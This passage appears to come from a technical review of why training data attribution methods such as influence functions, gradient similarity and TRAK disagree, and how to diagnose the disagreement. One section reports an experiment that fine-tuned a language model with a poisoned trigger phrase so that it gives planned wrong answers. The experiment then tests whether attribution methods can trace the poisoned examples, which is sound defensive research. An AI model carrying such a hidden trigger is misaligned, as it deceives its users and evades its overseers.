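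Despite this, removing either list and retraining had similar effects. On the sentiment task, removing the 500 training examples whose representations were closest to the query lowered the probability of the originally predicted class by 0.54. Removing the influence function's top 500 lowered it by 0.53, and removing random examples lowered it by 0.02. Both lists may consist largely of examples with the same label as the query, in which case removing either one would make the model less likely to predict that label.

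Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and used twelve methods to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. The methods draw on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. Rank correlations between gradient methods and embedding models were negligible. The methods grouped by source in largely the same way for every model and dataset.

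They also measured agreement on pairs of documents. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs and fitted a logistic regression to predict which document one method ranks higher from the difference between another method's scores for the two documents. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods used the same source. When the sources differed, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only when word overlap was paired with an embedding model.

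Some pairings, such as gradient similarity and the influence function, had high accuracy but an average rank correlation near zero. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of documents without agreement on the full ranking. This interpretation seems doubtful, because a ranking consists entirely of pairwise comparisons. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A regression with one variable and no intercept can only copy the first method's order or reverse it, and it is fitted separately for each query. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, so an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. If τ were 0.6 on half the queries and −0.6 on the rest, the average would be zero and the accuracy 0.8. Substituting one method for the other would then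 reverse most of the ranking on half the queries.

The influence function also doesn't always agree with simpler gradient methods. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li et al.) compared the effect of one gradient step with the effect of re-optimising the model, which is what the influence function estimates. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.04 on pictures of clothing and 0.06 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One step and five steps gave nearly the same ranking, with τ at 0.96 and 0.97. The effects of one step and of re-optimising belong to different specifications, so a low correlation between them needn't mean that either is wrong.

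Most people read only the top of the list, where the results are just as mixed. Schoenegger and Roth looked for the documents whose five nearest neighbours overlapped most under different methods. Raw gradients and an embedding model shared at most four of the five neighbours on both the fact-tracing and the coding data. Raw gradients and keyword matching shared at most one. Two random lists of five from 1,000 documents share a document about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a search over many documents would turn up one shared neighbour by chance.

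Agreement on the top-ranked examples can also be misleading. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), every method's top examples for a generated skateboarding picture were skateboarding scenes, even though some of the methods were image encoders that compare pictures without using the generator.

These comparisons are between methods on the same query, so none of them is a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example shows why a researcher also needs the correlation between scores for different queries, which takes almost no extra computation once the scores exist.

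### Shared method variance

Campbell and Fiske describe independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between repeats of the same test shows reliability, agreement between very different tests shows validity, and most comparisons fall somewhere in between. Comparisons between attribution methods that use the same gradients are close to the reliability end.

Suppose two methods' scores are $T+E+e_1$ and $T+E+e_2$, where T is the true effect, E is an error they share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate errors. If all the parts are independent and have variances of 1, 4, 1 and 1, the methods correlate

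$$\frac{1+4}{1+4+1}=0.83$$

with each other but only $1/\sqrt6=0.41$ with the true effect. A noiseless retraining measurement, which doesn't contain E, would show the lower figure. This is why agreement with retraining counts for more, and why it was worrying when Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution methods correlated strongly with one another but not with leave-one-out effects.

The close match between Grad-Dot and the influence function on BERT may have such a cause. The two formulas differ only by the inverse Hessian, and heavy damping makes that matrix close to a multiple of the identity. Pezeshkpour and colleagues approximated the inverse with an iterative procedure and used a large scaling factor to help it converge. With a large factor and too few iterations, the procedure returns roughly a multiple of the original gradient, so the influence scores are nearly proportional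 to Grad-Dot's. The match would then not be evidence about whether curvature matters.

Sometimes one measure depends on another by design. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a text encoder to reproduce rankings from gradient cosines. Agreement between the encoder and those cosines shows that the training worked, but adds no evidence that the cosines measure influence.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found shared method variance in a neighbouring field by building the full table of correlations. It compared measures of how well an explanation reflects a language model's workings (faithfulness) and how easily people can understand it (readability). Faithfulness measures correlated about 0.5 with one another and 0.0 to 0.3 with readability measures, as they should. But faithfulness measures agreed more closely when they altered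 the model in the same way, or when they compared its outputs in the same way.

Retraining is a more independent but noisy check. Deng and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with leave-one-out effects on neural networks and rated all nine no better than random. On the LDS, which has a stronger signal, they rated TRAK much better than random.

### Randomising the model's weights

An attribution score should depend on the trained model. The standard check for this replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the scores. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and others devised this check for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a prediction, after noticing that some maps didn't depend on the model's parameters.

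*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied the check to training examples, ranking them for 500 queries with a trained model and again with an untrained one, on six datasets of images, text and tables. Comparing raw inputs gives a correlation of exactly 1 between the two rankings because it doesn't use the model, and BM25 would fail for the same reason. Comparing activations from all the hidden layers gave a correlation of about 0.8 on handwritten digits, so an untrained network would have produced much the same list. The influence function, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos all had correlations within 0.1 of zero on every dataset.

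The results on BERT were more mixed. On the sentiment task, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that scores from the influence function and Grad-Dot had correlations of about −0.3 with scores from an untrained network, compared with −0.02 for the versions that normalise gradients. A negative correlation is also a problem, because it means the untrained network's scores partly predict the trained network's, in reverse.

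Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence, because random numbers would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that noise in an explanation lowers the correlation between explanations before and after randomisation, so the result can't be used to rank methods that pass. Failing is also ambiguous. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that randomisation may leave enough of a model's behaviour intact that a faithful explanation should stay similar. The check also can't rule out that the scores only reflect gradient length. Training changes which examples have long gradients, so a list ranked by gradient length alone would probably pass.

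### Gradient length

Hanawa and colleagues tested for this more directly by checking whether the top-ranked training example had the class that the model predicted for the query. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. For a small network, the influence function also succeeded 10 per cent of the time, Grad-Dot 71 per cent and Grad-Cos 99 per cent. A few training images with extremely large gradient norms repeatedly ranked first under the influence function and Grad-Dot, whatever the query's class.

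The result for Grad-Cos is less impressive than it looks. In a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show, the cosine between two gradients is

$$\cos(r,r')\cos(x,x'),$$

where x and x′ are the inputs and r and r′ list the model's errors for each class. The first factor can't be negative when the two examples have the same label, but it can be when the labels differ. The formula therefore favours examples of the same class, even before anyone asks whether they influenced the model.

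Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each of the 6,920 sentiment training examples as a query and checked whether it ranked first in its own list. With Grad-Cos, it did 95.9 per cent of the time. With Grad-Dot and the influence function, it did 0.01 per cent of the time, or for about one example in the whole training set. We would expect this low rate if the same example topped every list, and they attribute it to a few examples with large gradients. An outlier could have more effect on a well-learned example than that example has on itself, but this is hard to believe of nearly 7,000 examples.

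The common check for mislabelled examples can't separate influence from gradient length. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that mislabelled examples tend to have a large influence on themselves. In Grad-Dot, an example's influence on itself is its squared gradient length. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) uses gradient length itself as the measure of influence.

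Dividing each gradient by its length stops outliers from dominating, but it also changes what the score measures. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) explains that it is equivalent to searching for examples that change the query's loss most for a given change in the overall loss. Suppose document A lowers the query's loss by 0.02 and changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while document B lowers it by 0.01 and changes little else. A normalised score can rank B above A, although deleting A would raise the query's loss more.

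The removal experiments on BERT suggest that gradient length carries some information. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 highest-scoring of 10,000 examples from the sentence-pair task, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.45 with Grad-Dot and 0.28 with Grad-Cos. On the sentiment task, the two methods produced almost equal drops. Normalised scores therefore seem better for finding documents specific to a query, and raw scores may be better for predicting the effect of a large deletion.

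### Answer format

Normalising doesn't rule out every rival explanation. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* varied the task and the answer format separately, much as Campbell and Fiske varied trait and method. It took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia and school mathematics, and wrote each set in seven formats, such as true or false, four lettered options, and structured text. It computed noise-corrected gradient cosines between the 35 resulting datasets.

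Pairs of datasets with different tasks but the same kind of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Pairs with the same questions but different kinds of answer had a similarity of about zero, no higher than pairs that shared neither. This pattern held for models from four families and from early in pretraining onwards.

The same bias appears in data LESS selected for fine-tuning. When the target benchmark had lettered answers, such answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool it came from. When the benchmark called for step-by-step reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common.

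This counts against reading a high score as a sign that an example taught the relevant skill or fact. The example may still have had influence, because training on lettered answers may well improve performance on a lettered test, as the study acknowledges. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about the tendency to agree with any statement, which is a nuisance in most questionnaires but is what a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure.

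### When similar examples really are influential

One objection to these tests is that influence and similarity should correlate. A model that answers a question about a bridge probably learned the answer from texts about that bridge. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this for the setting it analyses. If a query and a training input have correlation α, the size of the influence function scales by α, provided α is large enough. An attribution score unrelated to similarity would therefore be suspicious.

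A researcher has to check whether the attribution score predicts anything about retraining effects that text similarity doesn't. The partial correlation measures this by correlating the score with the measured retraining effect while controlling for similarity. Suppose a score correlates 0.8 with similarity and 0.5 with the retraining effect. If similarity correlates 0.6 with the retraining effect, the partial correlation is 0.04, and the score adds almost nothing to similarity. If similarity correlates only 0.3 with the retraining effect, the partial correlation is 0.45, and the score contains a lot of information that similarity lacks. The score's correlation with similarity is 0.8 in both cases, so that figure alone can't show whether the score adds information.

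A partial correlation near zero doesn't prove that the score is wrong, since similarity may be why those documents had their effect. BM25 also measures similarity with error because it misses paraphrases, so holding it constant leaves some similarity in the comparison and can make a score look more informative than it is. A researcher should therefore also include embedding similarity, gradient length and answer format. Campbell and Fiske warn that even then the result only distinguishes the score from the other measures in the table.

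Experiments can separate influence from similarity more cleanly by changing a document's influence while keeping its text the same. A researcher could train one model with a single copy of a document and another with ten copies. The document is equally similar to the query in both cases, but removing one copy should affect the second model much less. A score that measures the leave-one-out effect should therefore be lower for the second model, while one that only measures similarity should not change.

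## Where the disagreement among methods comes from

Suppose a model with two parameters is at a minimum of its training loss. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Two of the training examples, a and b, have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient similarity scores a at 2 and b at 1. The influence function first divides by the curvature in each direction, so it scores a at 2/4 = 0.5 and b at 1/1 = 1, leaving out the common factor 1/n.

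Both rankings are correct, but they measure different effects. A small training step on example *a* lowers the query's loss twice as much as the same step on example *b*. But if one of them is deleted and the model is retrained to the new minimum, deleting *b* raises the query's loss about twice as much as deleting *a*. This is because *a* affects a parameter that the other training examples tightly constrain, so the parameter changes little when *a* is removed.

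In the same example, the rankings can also differ for worse reasons. With damping of 3, the influence function's scores become 2/7 = 0.29 and 1/4 = 0.25, which puts a first again. A poor estimate of the Hessian or a new seed can also reverse the order. Two conflicting rankings therefore have four possible causes, and each needs a different test.

| Cause | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Different target quantities | Compute both targets exactly on a small model and compare their rankings |
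| Approximation error | Compare each method's scores with its own target, computed exactly |
| Tuning | Change one setting of one method and keep everything else |
| Noise | Repeat one method with the same settings and a new seed |

Training noise can be large enough to reorder a list by itself, but the other three causes remain after someone has averaged it away.

### Exact rankings under different specifications

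Li and colleagues define a specification by its behaviour measure, intervention and training process. They ran the test for different targets on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using a logistic regression whose loss has a single minimum, so they could compute effects almost exactly. They trained the model on 20,000 images, ranked 1,000 candidate images for each of 1,000 queries, and changed one part of the specification at a time.

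| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in top 5% | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss, soft margin | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour measure | Loss, hard margin | 0.75 | 93% | 82% |
| Behaviour measure | Loss, logit | 0.41 | 79% | 57% |
| Intervention | Removal, extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 | 94% | 78% |
| Intervention | Removal, extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 59% | 75% |
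| Training process | One step, five steps | 0.96 | 91% | 99% |
| Training process | One step, re-optimising | 0.04 | 38% | 52% |

The soft margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. It rises whenever the loss falls, so the soft margin and the loss must give the same ranking. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The correct class's logit alone differs most from the loss because it can rise without improving the prediction if the other classes' logits rise too.

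τ understates the agreement at the top of the list. One step and re-optimising give almost unrelated rankings overall, yet they share 38 per cent of their top 5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random lists. In the row for the smallest extra weight, the order is almost identical but more than a fifth of the signs differ. A small constant shift between the two sets of effects would explain this, since it preserves the order but changes the sign of some effects near zero.

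A check with a small neural network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for the behaviour measure. For the intervention, however, τ was close to zero, and the signs of removal and extra weight matched only 5 to 11 per cent of the time, whereas unrelated effects would match about half the time. The network was probably still improving, so further training changed the loss in the same direction under both interventions. Because the comparison reversed the sign of one effect, the two would then appear opposite. If so, this result is little evidence on whether removing and reweighting an image are different questions.

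Li and colleagues also kept the specification fixed and compared first-order estimates with exact effects. For the loss and the hard margin, agreement fell as they increased the training step from 0.01 to 1. It stayed high for the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters. The influence function's estimates also moved further from the results of exact re-optimisation as the example's extra weight grew. Linearisation error shrinks as the intervention shrinks, so one can recognise it by making the intervention smaller. In the two-parameter example, however, the two rankings will disagree no matter how small the step is.

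### Choosing the behaviour measure

Exact effects take too much computation to measure on larger models, so Li and colleagues tested whether methods could find mislabelled training data. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and used 5,000 images with verified labels as queries. A mislabelled image should rank as harmful to the verified ones. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every mislabelled image ranks above every correctly labelled one and about 0.20 if the order is random. LiSSA is the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used for influence functions.

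| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA easily beats TracIn when behaviour is measured with the loss, but loses badly to it when behaviour is measured with the logit. Using one behaviour measure for every method in a benchmark can therefore predetermine which method wins.

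However, the question was the same in all nine cases, so if the logit simply described the damage from wrong labels better, it should have helped LiSSA too. The measure may partly compensate for flaws in a particular estimate. LiSSA ran for only 50 iterations here, although it can need thousands, so it could have worked better with the margin because the calculation was unfinished, and not because of a general property of influence functions.

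Removing the 10 per cent of images that TracIn ranked most harmful, then retraining, raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Removing random images instead lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing only 1 per cent lowered accuracy with every method, and by 2.6 points even when the images were random. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise among the few top-ranked images, but that can't explain the drop after removing random images. The cause may be the batch size. With batches of 128, the remaining 44,550 images leave only six for the last batch, and a training step on six images is very noisy.

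The measure mattered even more for language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions whose responses contain an explanation and then an answer. They changed the answer to a wrong one in 500 responses and swapped in an irrelevant explanation in another 500. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin found the wrong answers with an area of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method. Scores based on the explanation's loss had an area of only 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. The order reversed for the irrelevant explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.60 with the explanation's loss and 0.24 with the answer's margin.

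The loss averaged over the whole response found wrong answers less well than irrelevant explanations, since one wrong letter hardly changes the average.

In another experiment, fine-tuning taught the model to give a wrong answer when a prompt contained both a certain context and a trigger phrase, which it did on 81 per cent of such prompts. The training data held 500 poisoned examples and 500 harmless ones that had the trigger phrase in another context. For triggered queries with the wrong answer as the target, TracIn found the poisoned examples with an area of 0.87 using the answer's logit, 0.48 using the response's loss and 0.10 using the explanation's loss. When the query lacked the trigger, or the target was the correct answer, no behaviour measure exceeded 0.31 with any gradient method.

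Deleting the top 500 examples from TracIn's best ranking and retraining cut the rate of planned wrong answers to 5.3 per cent, close to the 5.0 per cent from deleting all the poison. But a fall in that rate isn't always good evidence for a ranking. LESS with the response's loss found only 11 per cent of the poisoned examples, yet the average rate after deletion was 62 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. Those figures are consistent with two runs at about 79 per cent and one at about 28, in which the model mostly failed to learn the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

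No method was best everywhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, where fine-tuning instilled the behaviour less reliably, a comparison of internal representations reached 0.63 and TracIn's best result was 0.46.

### Why similarity and gradient methods disagree

A formula from Li and colleagues shows where methods can part company. By the chain rule, each gradient is the product of two things: how the model's outputs respond to its parameters, written J, and how the loss or behaviour measure responds to the outputs, written s. With the sign used here, the estimated effect of removing $z_m$ is proportional to

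$$s_q^{\top}\,J_q\,R\,J_m^{\top}\,s_m.$$

The vector $s_q$ comes from the behaviour measure and $s_m$ from the model's error on the training example. The matrix R represents the training process. It is the identity for a single gradient step and the inverse Hessian for re-optimisation.

Methods that compare internal representations leave out both error terms, the s vectors, so they can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. Li and colleagues put the two vectors back into such a comparison on Qwen3-8B, and the area for finding wrong answers rose from 0.10 to as much as 0.98. Adding only one of the vectors at the same layer made detection worse. At the last layer, the best result was 0.56. On the mislabelled photographs, restoring $s_m$ raised the area only from 0.22 to 0.34. The missing error terms therefore explain much of the disagreement between similarity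 and gradient methods on the language task, but less of it on the photographs.

### Five gaps between influence functions and retraining

Influence functions are derived from leave-one-out retraining, yet the two often disagree on neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Juhan Bae and others explain the disagreement by going from retraining to the influence function in five steps and measuring how much the result changes at each one.

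1. Warm start: training begins at the finished model's parameters, not at the original random ones. A network with many minima may then end in a different one.
2. Proximity: a penalty keeps the parameters close to the finished model's. Damping has this effect.
3. Non-convergence: the finished model's own predictions take the place of the training labels, so that further training on the full data would change nothing.
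4. Linearisation: local approximations replace the network and its loss. The solution is then exactly the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
5. Solver: an iterative procedure finds that solution approximately.

The quantity after the third step is the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished model's parameters. The response to removing $z_m$ is the θ that minimises

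$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. The objective penalizes changes in these predictions, low loss on $z_m$ and distance from the trained model's parameters.

The third step removes the effect of unfinished training, as an example with the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows. If training stops at 3.5, before reaching the mean of 4, then deleting the 3 and training to convergence raises the parameter by 0.83, to 4.33. Of that rise, 0.5 would have happened with the 3 still there, so the deletion accounts for only 0.33. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response is 0.17 and the influence function gives 0.125. Both exclude the effect of unfinished training, but they are too small as estimates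 of the 0.33 because the gradient from the 3 is half as large at 3.5 as it is at 4.

Bae et al. deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several models. They measured each gap as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The scale of the outputs varies by task, so the gaps are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
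|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple network, digits | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Simple network, clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

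For the neural networks, nearly all of the difference arises in the first three steps, which change the quantity being estimated. The approximation errors in the last two steps are small, though larger for the language model. The sizes of the steps don't add up to the total gap because each size is a distance, which can't be negative, while the changes themselves can cancel. On the digits, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are almost equal, as they would be if one step moved the outputs away and another moved them back.

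Small average errors can still disturb a ranking when the effects are also small. LeNet's linearisation and solver errors on the digits were each at most 0.001, but the rank correlation between its influence scores and the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52, compared with 0.76 to 0.99 for the other four networks. The rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12 for all five networks. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 20 deletions per network.

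Subtracting a control run of further training on the full data recovers part of the agreement. On four datasets, this raised the correlation with further training from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92.

The paper concludes that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question than is normally assumed". This helps people who build solvers, because it gives them a target to check the solver's errors against. It helps less when a developer wants to know what the model would have answered if a forum post had never been in the training data, because influence functions instead estimate the behaviour of a model trained to stay close to its old predictions. Bae and colleagues reply that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require exact retraining effects. Each of those uses then needs its own evidence.

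### Approximating the curvature

The solver errors in that study were small partly because the solver ran for 5,000 to 10,000 iterations, with five repeats. Larger models usually need a simplified Hessian. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured what each simplification does to the scores. They trained small networks on 1,797 tiny images of digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting, and simplified the Hessian in four steps:

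- The Gauss-Newton Hessian leaves out the curvature of the network's own outputs.
- The block-diagonal version also ignores interactions between layers.
- EK-FAC restricts each layer's directions of curvature to combinations built from two small matrices, but measures the curvature along each direction.
- K-FAC, an older method, uses the same directions but estimates the curvature along them by multiplying the two matrices' eigenvalues.

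The two-parameter example shows how ignoring the links between layers can distort influence scores. Suppose each parameter belongs to a different layer, and both off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 1. The exact influence scores of a and b are then 0 and 1. Treating the layers separately still gives 0.5 and 1, so a gets half of b's score even though a's true first-order effect is zero.

Hong and colleagues measured the numerical error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which should return the original gradient. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total error and to the total fall in the LDS for an eight-layer network.

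| Step | Error, 10 passes | Fall in LDS, 10 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | Fall in LDS, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS, but larger approximation errors did not reliably lower the LDS more. After ten passes through the data, the Gauss-Newton step caused 4 per cent of the numerical error but 72 per cent of the loss in LDS. After 1,000 passes it hardly affected the LDS, because the part it leaves out is proportional to the model's remaining errors. These percentages are shares of a total loss that shrank late in training, when all the methods performed more alike. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and discarded curvature below 0.0001, so the shares may differ in ordinary use. The networks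 were small, and the results may not apply to language models.

Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on larger models with ASTRA, which refines EK-FAC's solution. The gain was greatest for convolutional image networks, where EK-FAC makes extra assumptions, including that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. On images of clothing, the better solution helped much more after averaging over several models. Correcting one source of error may therefore show little benefit until another is also corrected.

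ASTRA's LDS of about 0.5 for single models and the near-zero correlations that Bae and the others found with retraining are compatible. The LDS test removes half the data, which gives a much stronger signal than removing one example, as the retraining tests did.

### Errors in TRAK

TRAK's linear model, random projection and formula for dropping one example are all approximations. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, by Tong, Zou and others, derives the size of the error from each in two extreme cases, when the query is itself the training example and when the two are independent.

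The formula for dropping an example adds almost no error in either the related or the independent case. The linear model's error can be as large as the influence being estimated, so the sizes of the scores aren't accurate and their exact ranking may change. But influence is much larger in the related case than in the independent one, and the linear model preserves that difference.

TRAK's projection can erase the difference between scores for related and unrelated examples. Before TRAK multiplies by the model's error, the score of training example $z_m$ for itself is $\phi_m^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_m$. These self-scores add up to k, the number of dimensions after compression, because the matrix $\Phi(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}$ projects onto k dimensions. Without compression they would add up to d, the number of parameters, so the projection reduces their average to k/d of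 its uncompressed value. Scores for independent queries fall only to about √(k/d) of theirs. With a million parameters and 10,000 dimensions, related scores would become 100 times smaller and unrelated ones only 10 times smaller.

This can happen even when compression approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees, because the score also depends on the inverse of the compressed matrix.

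In a simulation with 200 parameters, related and unrelated influences lose their separation. The table gives the ratio of the 5th percentile of related influences to the 95th percentile of unrelated ones. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Quantity | Weak related ÷ strong unrelated |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear model | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 150 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, k = 100 | 1.11 |
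| TRAK, k = 50 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 20 | 0.42 |

The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, and most neural networks have more. TRAK can also predict retraining results much better than chance on networks with far more parameters than k, so the formula may be too pessimistic there. Still, if TRAK and another method rank the same documents near the top but in a different order, TRAK's approximations are a plausible cause. Increasing k and checking whether the order stops changing would test that.

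### Methods that assume the wrong optimiser

Most methods that follow a training run assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large. Suppose gradients in the opening example have typically had size 4 for the first parameter and size 1 for the second. After dividing by these sizes, a scores 0.5 and b scores 1. Gradient similarity would still rank a first, even though an AdamW step on b helps the query more.

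*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of unrolled differentiation that follows AdamW's updates and running averages. It estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one training step and then continuing the run as before. The paper compares this method with one that assumes plain gradient descent, on models all trained with AdamW. The table gives rank correlations with the exact effects.

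| Model and data | Learning rate | Assumes plain descent | Follows AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Simple network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
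| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The method that accounts for the optimiser used in training did better in every setting than the one that assumes plain gradient descent. Both estimate the same quantity, so the improvement is a reduction in approximation error. The learning rate sometimes mattered more than correcting for the optimiser. On the simple network, the uncorrected method did far better at the lowest learning rate than the corrected method did at the highest.

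Once the scores were calculated for the correct optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how omitting an example would change the parameters. That error accumulates over the training steps after the omitted example, so scores are less accurate for examples from early in training. Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the size of the error without retraining, and its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use it to check whether two methods disagree mainly about documents whose scores are unreliable.

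### Damping and other settings

With damping λ, the scores in the two-parameter example are 2/(4 + λ) for a and 1/(1 + λ) for b. They are equal at λ = 2, and b ranks first when λ is smaller and a when it is larger.

Damping is also the proximity penalty in the proximal Bregman response function, so changing it changes the target that the influence function estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors on digits but widened the proximity gap. More damping therefore makes the influence function estimate its target more accurately, but moves that target further from the result of retraining.

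Stopping the solver early adds damping that nobody chose. After J iterations with step size α, Wang and colleagues show, the solver approximately returns the answer for damping of

$$\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha J}.$$

In the opening example with no damping and α = 0.1, the scores of a and b are 0.20 and 0.10 after one iteration, the same ratio as under gradient similarity. They are 0.46 and 0.41 after five iterations, and 0.49 and 0.52 after seven. Two people who use the same formula and the same nominal damping can therefore get opposite rankings if they run the solver for different numbers of iterations.

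Extra damping mainly suppresses directions of low curvature, and Wang and colleagues found that these carry much of the useful information. On the digits and clothing datasets, restricting influence scores to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. The solver converged in the high-curvature directions first, and the LDS kept rising as it converged in the others. The LDS was also very sensitive to the solver's step size. The best step size was 1 on one dataset, 0.1 on two and 0.01 on another, whereas with ASTRA, 0.01 worked for all four.

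In some published comparisons, influence functions computed with LiSSA do worse than the plain gradient product. This may reflect poor tuning rather than the method itself, because LiSSA approaches the exact solution if it runs long enough with a suitable step size. A fair comparison would tune every method about equally and show how each method's results vary over reasonable settings.

Researchers can derive the damping from the training run instead of searching for it, as Wang and colleagues did when they used the value that SOURCE implies. Those who pick the damping with the highest LDS should measure the final LDS on other queries and other retrained models. Otherwise the result partly reflects how well the damping fits the noise in the models used to choose it.

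### Diagnosing two conflicting rankings

Suppose Grad-Dot ranks the forum post about the bridge first and an influence function ranks it 900th. The developer can check for the following causes in order, starting with those that take the least computation to test.

1. **Check that the lists are comparable.** Both methods should score the same documents for the same query, with the same word-pieces in the loss. A correlation close to −1 usually means that one method subtracts in the opposite order.

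2. **Write down both specifications.** Grad-Dot estimates the effect of one more training step, and the influence function estimates the effect of removing the post and re-optimising nearby. The rankings may therefore both be right. The developer should still continue, because noise and poor tuning can occur at the same time.

3. **Measure the noise.** Repeat each method with new projections or sampled labels, and with new seeds if the claim is about future models. If repeats of one method correlate at 0.5 and repeats of the other at 0.8, two methods with the same target would correlate at only about √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63. An observed correlation near that value needs no further explanation.

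4. **Vary the settings.** Run the solver until the scores stop changing, then try damping values ten times smaller and ten times larger. If the post moves from 900th to 5th within that range, the influence function hasn't given a usable rank for it. For TRAK, the developer should also increase k.

5. **Match the specifications one part at a time.** Give both methods the same behaviour measure, such as the log-probability of the wrong year, and the same checkpoint. Then change the training process, for example by replacing Grad-Dot's single step with many. The change that brings the lists closest together points to the main difference between the targets, although the answer may depend on the order of the changes.

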